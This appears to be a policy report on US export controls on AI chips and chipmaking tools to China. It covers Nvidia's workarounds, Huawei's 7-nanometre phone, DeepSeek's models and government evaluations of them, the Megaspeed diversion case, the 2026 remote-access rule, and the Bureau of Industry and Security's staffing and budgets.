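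The original mistake looks like a failure of understanding. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, BIS put too much weight on link speed as a choke point and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. CSIS adds that makers could evade the limit by selling chips with configurable speeds, but that seems doubtful because the rule covered any chip "programmable to have" the faster link. Officials may instead have knowingly left room for American companies to keep selling, and been surprised only by how good the permitted chips were.

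The delay over the next year is harder to blame on poor understanding. Nvidia began selling the A800 openly in November 2022, and by March 2023 Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800. BIS published its revision in October 2023 and put it into force that November, after working through 43 public comments and discussing new parameters with its advisers. Allen told a House panel that Chinese companies used the time to buy large numbers of H800s, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities*. In Allen's account, departments argue over whether to make a surprise attack or none at all, then settle on an "attack without the surprise". Allen's other example is the control on high-bandwidth memory, which the government signalled in July 2024 and announced in December. In both cases the government knew about the problem but did not act,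 or at least acted slowly, and more intelligence would probably not have helped much.

### Setting a better threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed as a criterion. It kept the arithmetic score, now called total processing performance, and added performance density, which is that score divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Exporting a data-centre chip to China now requires a full licence if the chip scores 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. Exporters of somewhat weaker chips must give the bureau 25 days' notice.

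Suppose a chip of 800 square millimetres scores 4,800, which gives a density of 6. If its maker splits the design into two chips of 400 square millimetres, each scores 2,400. A threshold of 4,800 alone would cover neither, and the buyer would order twice as many. But their density is still 6, so the new rule covers them. According to CSET, BIS didn't simply lower the threshold to 1,600 because that would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which officials did not want to control.

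According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. For the A800, dropping the link condition must have been enough, since the chip kept the arithmetic speed that had put the A100 over the threshold. The density threshold was useful mainly against the next workaround. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day". The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory speed, which was the main strength of the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China.

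### Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

In September 2023 Huawei's new phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The number refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. American rules had set the threshold for such chips at 14 or 16 nanometres. SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the tool that leading factories use to print their finest circuits. It had ordered one in 2018, but export controls blocked the sale.

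A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The wavelength limits how close together it can print lines:

smallest distance between line centres = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so in a single exposure they can print lines no closer than about 72 nanometres apart. A 7-nanometre process needs some lines about 40 nanometres apart.

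Factories get round this limit by printing in stages, which is called multi-patterning. They print and etch every second line, coat the wafer again, align it to within a few nanometres, and print the remaining lines in the gaps. In principle this halves the spacing to about 36 nanometres. But every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield. A factory can therefore make working 7-nanometre chips well before it can make them cheaply in large numbers.

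Officials could have known most of this beforehand. TSMC had used the same technique for its early 7-nanometre production, and in 2018 Huawei had launched a 7-nanometre phone processor that it designed and TSMC made. In July 2022, three months before the first major chip rule, the teardown firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was already making a small 7-nanometre chip for mining bitcoin.

At least some American officials understood the danger too. After American diplomacy in March 2023, about six months before the phone appeared, the Netherlands agreed to restrict its most advanced deep ultraviolet machines and tools that could help a factory reach 7 nanometres by multi-patterning. CSIS treats the phone as the most dramatic sign that Washington had underestimated China's ability to work around technical thresholds. That may be true of the 2022 rule, but by the following spring the remaining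 surprise was probably how soon SMIC could make enough of these chips for a mass-market phone. To judge that, officials would have needed information about SMIC's yield.

The phone showed that EUV was not a choke point for 7-nanometre chips. It may still be one for more advanced chips, since Allen said in December 2025 that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nanometres for years. It is more useful to ask how advanced a factory's chips can be without EUV, and at what cost, than to ask the original question of whether it can make advanced chips at all.

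Export controls also cover less exotic machines, such as those that etch and coat wafers between exposures. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on more chipmaking equipment, including a new category for tools that factories use in both older and advanced production. These tools are hard to control because many of their buyers make ordinary chips. CSIS describes an SMIC site where a bridge with an automated overhead track could carry wafers between an advanced factory and an older one that could still buy many tools, so in practice the two were a single factory. A satellite might photograph such a bridge, but an analyst would need to know what it carried to see why it mattered. BIS now requires exporters to treat a physical connection of this kind as a warning sign.

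### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which works through problems step by step, in January 2025. The company claimed that R1 outperformed OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and that its models had cost far less to develop than American ones. According to The Cipher Brief, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading American AI developers.

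The article lists signs that analysts could have followed. Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek since its founding in 2023, reporting its pursuit of human-level AI and even the size of an office (1,950 square metres). The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. Its home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024.

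Most of these signs are weak on their own. Many start-ups get glowing profiles and rent large offices, and a subsidy scheme would have directed analysts to a city rather than to a particular company. The Cipher Brief acknowledges that it has the benefit of hindsight. A stronger sign came in July 2024, when Liang said that money had never been the company's problem and that the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips". Analysts could have inferred that a well-funded laboratory was training models large enough for chips to be its main constraint. They also knew, or could have known, that H800s had been legally on sale in China for months.

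The 2022 controls rested on the idea that AI capability depends on the quality and number of a developer's chips. It also depends on how efficiently engineers use them, and DeepSeek's engineers were unusually good at this. The main difficulty in foreseeing the company's R1 model was therefore estimating how much a skilled team could get out of a limited stock of chips, rather than collecting the basic facts. American AI companies had strong reasons to make the same estimate, and many of them were surprised too, which makes the agencies' apparent failure more forgivable.

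### Has anyone proved an intelligence failure?

Public evidence does not show whether the agencies foresaw the three developments, because any warnings they gave may still be classified. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security named the intelligence community, along with open reporting and public comments, as a source of the concerns behind the changes. This suggests that the agencies were contributing something useful by then, but it does not show what they reported or when. The officials who said they were surprised may not have been the ones who received the warnings. Some may also have said they were surprised because it was easier than admitting they had not paid attention.

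One reply is that a warning does little good if the rule keeps the same loophole. If analysts told BIS in September 2022 that Nvidia could get around the rule by slowing the links between its chips, then someone failed to listen or to act, and Chinese companies still got their H800s. Another reply is that much of the necessary evidence was public, so secrecy can't explain why officials missed it.

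These replies are fairly convincing about the government as a whole, but they don't show that intelligence analysts were at fault. The Cipher Brief infers from officials' surprise over DeepSeek that the agencies had not issued a warning, and it recommends more resources for techno-economic intelligence. The inference is reasonable, but officials could have been just as surprised if they had ignored a good report. In that case, adding analysts would not help, because officials would ignore their reports too.

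### Testing the models themselves

DeepSeek and many other Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. Analysts can therefore test these models within days of their release, whereas the CIA analysts who studied Soviet mainframes had to rely on specifications that nobody had checked on an actual machine.

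The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is in the Commerce Department, as is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the center's first comparison, which tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

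That November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. It solved 56% of the tasks in a software engineering benchmark, compared with 55% for V3.1 and 63% for OpenAI's GPT-5. It slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test.

The most detailed results are for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. These are five of them:

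| Benchmark | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Translating software between languages (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

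CAISI combined the results using a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and sets the probability of success at 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)). CAISI fitted these values to all the results and converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. By this measure, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

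CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier because it performed much like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The CIA had dated the Soviet lag in computers in a similar way. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. It did worst on several tests DeepSeek had not reported, including the two that were not fully public. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the answers may end up in its training data.

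CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which gives some protection against bias. That matters because the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had presented the 2025 results as showing that "American AI dominates". Still, the eight-month figure depends on weighting five fields equally, and an official worried mainly about cyberattacks would want a different figure.

In July 2026, DW reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, written jointly by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute and published the same month, found it well behind the best American models at hacking. Both reports could be right, since the findings concern different abilities. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading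 models. In tests on 41 browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so on 20 on average. These preliminary results came from a small set of tests, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

### From a model back to its chips

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested V4 Pro on Nvidia H200 and B200 processors in the cloud. Its results show what the model can do, but not how well it would run on Huawei's processors. That makes the results less useful to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls chip exports.

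Analysts can use a model's published weights to estimate roughly how much computing power went into training it. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a fragment of text) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. If a model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need 2.5 million hours, so 2,000 such chips would take about 52 days. But only the developer knows how much text it used, and the estimate leaves out failed runs and earlier experiments. It also doesn't show whether the chips were bought before a rule changed, smuggled, made by Huawei or rented in another country.

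Developers can also save on computing by learning from other companies' models. A joint report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, gives more credit to open publication, which lets Chinese laboratories work close to the frontier despite a serious shortage of computing power. If either is right, a strong model is weak evidence that its developer had plenty of chips. Poor engineering choices can also hold a model back, so a weak one doesn't prove that its developer was short of chips.

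The same problem makes it hard to judge whether the controls work. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and named both export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models as pressures. If the gap widens, BIS won't be able to determine from benchmark scores alone how much of the change came from its chip rules.

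### The forecasts nobody remembers

These three cases are famous because things went wrong, so they can't show how often officials or analysts are wrong. A fair test would count every forecast made before the event, including the correct ones and the false alarms, but no complete list of those forecasts is public.

Some correct judgments are easy to find. BIS restricted AI chips in October 2022, nearly two months before ChatGPT made the importance of AI obvious, and CSIS calls this "a bold act of bureaucratic foresight". The officials who kept EUV machines out of China also seem to have been right that SMIC would struggle to get past 7 nanometres without them. False alarms are harder to find, because mistaken warnings about Chinese companies have probably stayed classified.

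## Tracing buyers and diverted chips

Analysts can estimate how many smuggled processors have reached China without identifying the smugglers, but a licensing officer at BIS has to judge one named buyer, often a company nobody in the office has heard of. The officer needs to know who controls the company, whether it has a plausible use for the order and whether it will keep the goods.

### From an order to a recommendation

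This example uses invented companies and figures. An American manufacturer wants to sell 500 AI servers, worth about $150 million, to a new cloud company in Malaysia.

An analyst would probably start with ownership, because it can settle whether the sale needs a licence. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence for advanced chips if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) therefore advises sellers to investigate a customer's corporate structure thoroughly. Shareholdings alone can mislead. For example, if a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of the Malaysian buyer, the Chinese company has a claim to only 36% of the buyer's profits but probably controls the buyer.

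Other records help to show whether the order makes sense:

- **Procurement notices.** Chinese universities and state bodies publish tenders and the names of winning suppliers. A notice might show that a sister company of the buyer has supplied an army research institute.
- **Shipping records.** These can show whether earlier deliveries stayed in Malaysia. Customs descriptions are often too broad to identify a chip, so analysts also look at weights and declared values.
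- **Payments.** A young company with little capital must have got $150 million from somewhere. It might have an ordinary bank loan, or a customer may have paid in advance, in which case the analyst needs to know who the customer is.
- **Electricity.** If each server draws 10 kilowatts, 500 of them need 5 megawatts before cooling. A building with a 1-megawatt supply could not run them.

Officials can also visit the site and compare serial numbers with the sales records. A visit is good evidence of what was there that day, but much less reliable for predicting what will be there in six months. An informant or an intercepted message may reveal what the buyer intends to do, which the other evidence seldom does.

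The analyst then links the companies, people, addresses, shipments and bank accounts in a network. Each link needs a source, a date and a judgment of its strength. Two companies that share a director are probably connected, but a shared registered address is weaker evidence because a company-services firm can register hundreds of unrelated clients at one office. Dates matter because a shareholder who sold their shares in 2023 does not control a shipment in 2026.

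The analyst uses the network to recommend that officials approve the sale, attach conditions such as a later inspection, ask the buyer more questions, refuse the licence or propose the company for the Entity List. A weak link may justify asking a question, which takes little effort, but a listing needs more evidence because it can cut a company off from American technology for years.

Chung's complaint that intelligence often reaches BIS as single reports matters here. A single report is usually one link, and an official who receives it without the rest of the network can't tell how much it adds. (This is one argument for placing intelligence officers inside BIS.)

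### Why most flags may be wrong

An agency can't investigate every company this closely, so it has to screen them first. For example, the data company Datenna was tracking 500,000 Chinese organisations with some link to defence, and its managing director told The Washington Times that he recommended focusing on about 2,000. Datenna sells this kind of tracking, and the 2,000 were his priorities rather than a count of proven offenders.

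Suppose that 2,000 of the 500,000 organisations are targets, and that a computer test correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test would flag 1,800 targets and 4,980 other organisations, so only about 27% of its flags would be right.

The table compares this test with three alternatives, all with invented error rates.

| Screening method | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
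|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,800 | 4,980 | 27% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 2,000 | 4,980 | 29% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,800 | 498 | 78% |
| First test, then a second that confirms 50% of targets and 5% of others | 900 | 249 | 78% |

Catching every target hardly improves the share of flags that are correct, because the wrong flags come from the much larger group of innocent organisations. Reducing false alarms improves it far more. A second check can also reduce false alarms, though in the example it misses half the targets that the first test found.

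The second check also has to be independent of the first. If a company register wrongly lists the army as a firm's owner, and a commercial database and a newspaper both copy that entry, all three will contain the same error. An analyst who counted them as three separate sources would become much more confident without any new evidence.

A flag from the first test therefore justifies investigating a company but is weak grounds for adding the company to the Entity List. A mistaken listing can also be hard to reverse, because removal takes a unanimous vote.

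Better screening would not necessarily lead to more listings. At the fiscal 2023 rate of 465 additions a year, BIS would need almost four years to list the 1,800 correctly flagged entities. But according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), BIS made no additions between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. The administration had held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

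### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore and a large buyer of Nvidia processors, ended the pause. It began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Most public information about the intelligence comes from unnamed officials who spoke to newspapers during a criminal investigation.

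A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, published on 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026), gives the official chronology. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

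American officials were also watching Alice Huang because they suspected her of spying. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) cites a New York Times report that she had been in contact with China's main spy agency for more than a year. China called the accusation groundless. In *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, 黃 (2026) reported in mid-November that the Justice Department had not determined whether she worked for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

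Accounts of the Commerce inquiry into Megaspeed differ. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department. According to 黃's summary of the New York Times account, Commerce stopped and handed over the case after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and cited the consent of a senior Commerce official. Commerce officials replied that the senior official had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) dates the lawyer's contact to August 2025 and notes that some reports described the handover as a way to keep the investigation from being tainted. If that was the reason for the handover, both accounts could be true.

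In their joint statement, the two departments did not mention a pause and presented the handover as the step after the site inspection. They meant the statement to correct "inaccurate information" in the press but did not identify the errors. They also praised their own "excellent work", so the statement is better evidence for its dates than for how well anyone handled the case.

The intelligence became public in late October 2026. On 29 October, *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Revell, 2026) relayed a report, citing US officials, that Huang had met several times with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset at Megaspeed. Huang called the dealings routine, according to *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (EconoTimes, 2026), which adds that Nvidia had reviewed where Megaspeed used its processors.

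A CIA report played some part in his departure. Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026) relays a claim that a White House memo by Rubio, a senior member of the administration, stated the CIA's findings more strongly than the agency had, and that this led to the resignation.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for not listing Megaspeed, saying that many other departments wanted the company listed but "Commerce had the pen". President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Lutnick, saying he was only being careful not to upset China. On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List.

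Nvidia has continued to defend its dealings. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told the House on 2 December that inspections had shown that Megaspeed was a real cloud business, according to *US Intelligence Finds More Spy Contacts at Nvidia's Buyer* (Shalev, 2026). David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, and Elon Musk have also expressed doubts about the allegations.

### Did the intelligence reach the decision?

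By June 2025 BIS had enough evidence to interview Megaspeed's chief executive, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months later, after the leaks, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Lack of proof can't explain the delay, because the legal standard for listing requires only specific facts that point to a risk.

It seems more likely to have waited for diplomatic reasons than to protect the criminal case, given Trump's remark and the 100 other companies on hold. A listing can warn a suspect, and prosecutors generally prefer other agencies not to interfere, but Megaspeed already knew about the investigation, since agents had visited its offices.

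The written procedure makes the delay harder to explain. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a law that would give Commerce 30 days to decide on Megaspeed, but the End-User Review Committee already has a 30-day deadline unless all its members agree to wait. State, Defense and Energy could in principle have outvoted Commerce. Treasury, which complained most strongly, joins the committee only where appropriate. Perhaps nobody made a formal proposal, or everyone agreed to wait, or the committee ignored its deadline. Public accounts don't show which of these happened, or whether the committee's members had seen the intelligence on Alice Huang.

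On this evidence, it looks more likely that officials had information about Megaspeed and didn't act on it than that they failed to collect it. That conclusion is tentative, because the officials who talked to reporters may have been the ones who wanted the company listed, and others may have had good reasons for caution that they couldn't discuss.

### Did its confidence survive retelling?

Under ODNI's analytic standards, American intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean a 55 to 80% chance, and they state their confidence in the evidence separately. An analyst can therefore judge something likely while having low confidence in the sources.

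Summaries can easily leave out these qualifications. Suppose analysts think there is a 70% chance that an executive works for a foreign spy agency and, if so, a 50% chance that the company is diverting chips. The chance that both are true is 35%. An adviser who has one paragraph to brief a superior might write that a company with a spy in charge is sending chips to China. Each claim has some basis in the analysis, but the analysts think they are probably not both true.

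Summaries can lose caveats without anyone being dishonest, because caveats take up space and the person writing the summary often wants a decision. An official who wants to delay can also distort the report by quoting only the caveats. The simplest protection is probably to put the analysts' own wording, including their stated probability and confidence, next to any summary.

It is hard to judge whether Rubio's memo went wrong in this way without both texts. Rubio could have had other information that justified stronger wording. The public evidence is also third-hand, because Hindustan Times was relaying another report about a memo about a CIA report. The CIA report concerned Jensen Huang, so the memo may have had more influence on who ran Nvidia than on whether BIS should list Megaspeed.

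### Did anyone establish diversion?

Officials have not publicly confirmed that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. BIS based the listing on risk and did not state that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Bot Mutiny, a news blog, found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed, and Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reported that the American and Singaporean investigations were continuing. On 29 November, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said that controls would be "tightened up" if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). His use of "if" suggests that the White House did not yet treat diversion as a fact.

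The reported links to Chinese intelligence don't establish that Megaspeed smuggled chips. According to Shalev, The New York Times reported on 8 December that several current and former Megaspeed executives had kept in contact with China's Ministry of State Security, and that officials suspected some of them of being assets. But Morales (2026), in *Multiple Megaspeed employees at heart of Nvidia chip smuggling scandal*, notes that Chinese citizens have a legal duty to cooperate with their country's intelligence work. If executives at many honest companies also have such contacts, the contacts are weaker evidence of smuggling. Morales also reports that analysts were still trying to work out whether smuggling had been the company's sole purpose from the start.

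CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) describes a different kind of clue, a large company's empty offices. A cloud company needs few desks and may keep its servers in somebody else's building, so empty offices are less suspicious than they look. Inspecting the data centres would be more informative.

Even if Teter's description is accurate, it leaves the question open. A real cloud business could have passed some of its chips on to others. It could also have kept every chip in Southeast Asia and rented their computing power to Chinese customers, which counting the servers would not reveal.

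The list of seven companies shows how hard the network can be to understand from outside. A Commerce official told Reuters that all seven had some link to Megaspeed. One, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. BIS named no parent company for Apex, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a customer, a supplier or something else. Bot Mutiny also lists a PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia. "PT" normally marks an Indonesian company, so an analyst would want to check both countries' company registers.

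It is unclear how far the listing reaches. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who estimated Huawei's output, noticed that BIS had left out a footnote it often uses to extend a listing to foreign-made products containing American technology. He doubted that the listing could block sales of AI chips to Megaspeed. BIS rejected his view, and a Commerce official said existing rules already covered all AI chips shipped abroad, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*.

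### The rule on remote access

On 16 November, a week before the listing, BIS announced controls on renting American chips in data centres abroad to Chinese companies. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls this the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), unusually credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, apparently because officials outside Commerce had taken over the drafting.

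*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS decides licence applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use because it does not think these systems pose the same threat.

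"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that BIS also uses for single chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is less than 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Huawei has at Horinger.

Operators have to count data centres together if they share work over a network. If one site provides Chinese customers with 500 H100s and a linked site provides 300, each is below the threshold, but their combined score is about 12.6 million, so they need a licence.

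BIS imposed a separate licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need these licences if they meet reporting requirements.

Inspectors checking for smuggling need to establish whether the chips are still in the building, but enforcing the new rule requires finding out who is using them remotely, how much computing power those users get in total, and whether either has changed since the sale. Changes matter because an operator that had no such customers when it bought the chips needs a licence if it later starts serving them above the threshold.

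Satellite images can show that a data centre is running but not whose software it runs. The best evidence is in customer contracts, payment records and the operator's logs of computer use, which belong to private companies and are mostly abroad. The exemption for recommendation systems creates more work because the same processors can rank videos or train a language model, and analysts have to work out which they are doing.

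BIS puts much of this burden on industry. Data centre operators, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. BIS had already used this approach on a smaller scale in January 2026, when it made such checks a condition of certain chip sales to China so that recipients would prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. Companies can't protect themselves by not asking, because "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look.

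A company checking its customers faces the same screening problem as an intelligence agency, but usually without access to secret intelligence. It also earns money from each customer it accepts, so BIS will need an independent way to test what operators report. Intelligence agencies could help by comparing operators' reports with payments or intercepted messages.

The rule may also improve estimates of China's computing power, in which rented chips were the largest and least certain component. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Their applications should give BIS its first official figures on how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. However, Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the bureau's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal.

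## Staff, skills and data: what audits and budgets show

The rule on remote access means BIS must review more licences and answer a harder question about each buyer. How well it copes will depend partly on how many staff it has and what they know. GAO's June 2025 audit is the best public evidence on this, and later budget documents update it. The agencies that supply BIS with intelligence publish almost nothing comparable, so outsiders know much less about them.

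### The 2025 audit

Between February 2024 and June 2025, GAO's auditors analysed BIS's figures for funding, staff and workload, compared its planning with the federal government's guide to workforce planning, and interviewed officials at Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. They did not test whether BIS had decided applications correctly, and they do not list any intelligence agency among those they interviewed.

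BIS's annual funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, rising by $97 million. After adjusting for inflation, the increase was 52%. The number of funded posts rose from 403 to 585, but 104 of the 182 new posts went to an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars, and does not work on export controls.

| Part of BIS | Funded posts in 2013 | Funded posts in 2024 |
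|---|---|---|
| Export Administration (licences and rules) | 217 | 218 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| Technology supply chain office | 0 | 104 |
| Management | 15 | 16 |

BIS processed 24,782 licence applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, an increase from about 114 to 174 for each post in Export Administration. Requests to classify goods, however, fell by a third. GAO pointed out that these counts don't reflect how long each task takes. An application to export a routine part to Canada counts the same as one to export an etching machine to China.

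BIS last drew up a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, to guide its budgets from 2018 to 2022. It stopped citing the plan after 2017, and by the time GAO asked about it, the staff who had worked on it had left. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model for an assessment in 2024, but did not share the model. Outsiders therefore can't check how BIS calculates the number of posts it requests from Congress.

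Commerce agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, including one for a long-term workforce plan. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and all four remain open.

### Budgets since the audit

| Fiscal year | BIS asked for | Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | not given | $191 million |
| 2026 | $303 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | no final decision by 30 November 2026 |

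BIS could not immediately use all of its 2025 funding because the White House budget office withheld $20 million, about a tenth of the total, in March of that year, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The administration then requested a large increase for 2026, which Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) says would have paid for nearly 200 enforcement agents. A Senate committee proposed much less, $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final figure was $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

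BIS wants a total of 1,077 posts for 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. A House bill would provide the whole $450 million and cut Commerce's export promotion agency by $142 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. However, Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported that Congress had not finished the annual spending bills and that temporary funding would run out on 11 December. One senator expected another temporary measure lasting until February or March. These measures normally hold agencies at their existing funding level, so BIS probably can't fill most of the new posts before spring.

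Most of the money would go to enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told a House committee that the enforcement unit would grow from 299 posts to 669, and enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. He said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", though the request would only a little more than double it.

The request also includes 38 specialised engineers and technical experts, who would be a substantial addition to Export Administration. Kessler described their job as supporting enforcement. They would assess whether an item needed a licence and appear as technical witnesses in criminal cases. This work is useful but different from estimating how many AI processors SMIC can make next year.

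### Who has left

The audit's figures end in 2024, and many people have left BIS since. The fullest account is TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026. It found that BIS's staff had shrunk by 101, or 19%, since 2024. Nearly a fifth of the staff in Export Administration had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for chip licences. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025.

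The supply chain office, which had received most of the new posts, lost about half of its roughly 85 people. *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (Sherman, 2026) criticised the removal of two of the office's key officials in January 2026.

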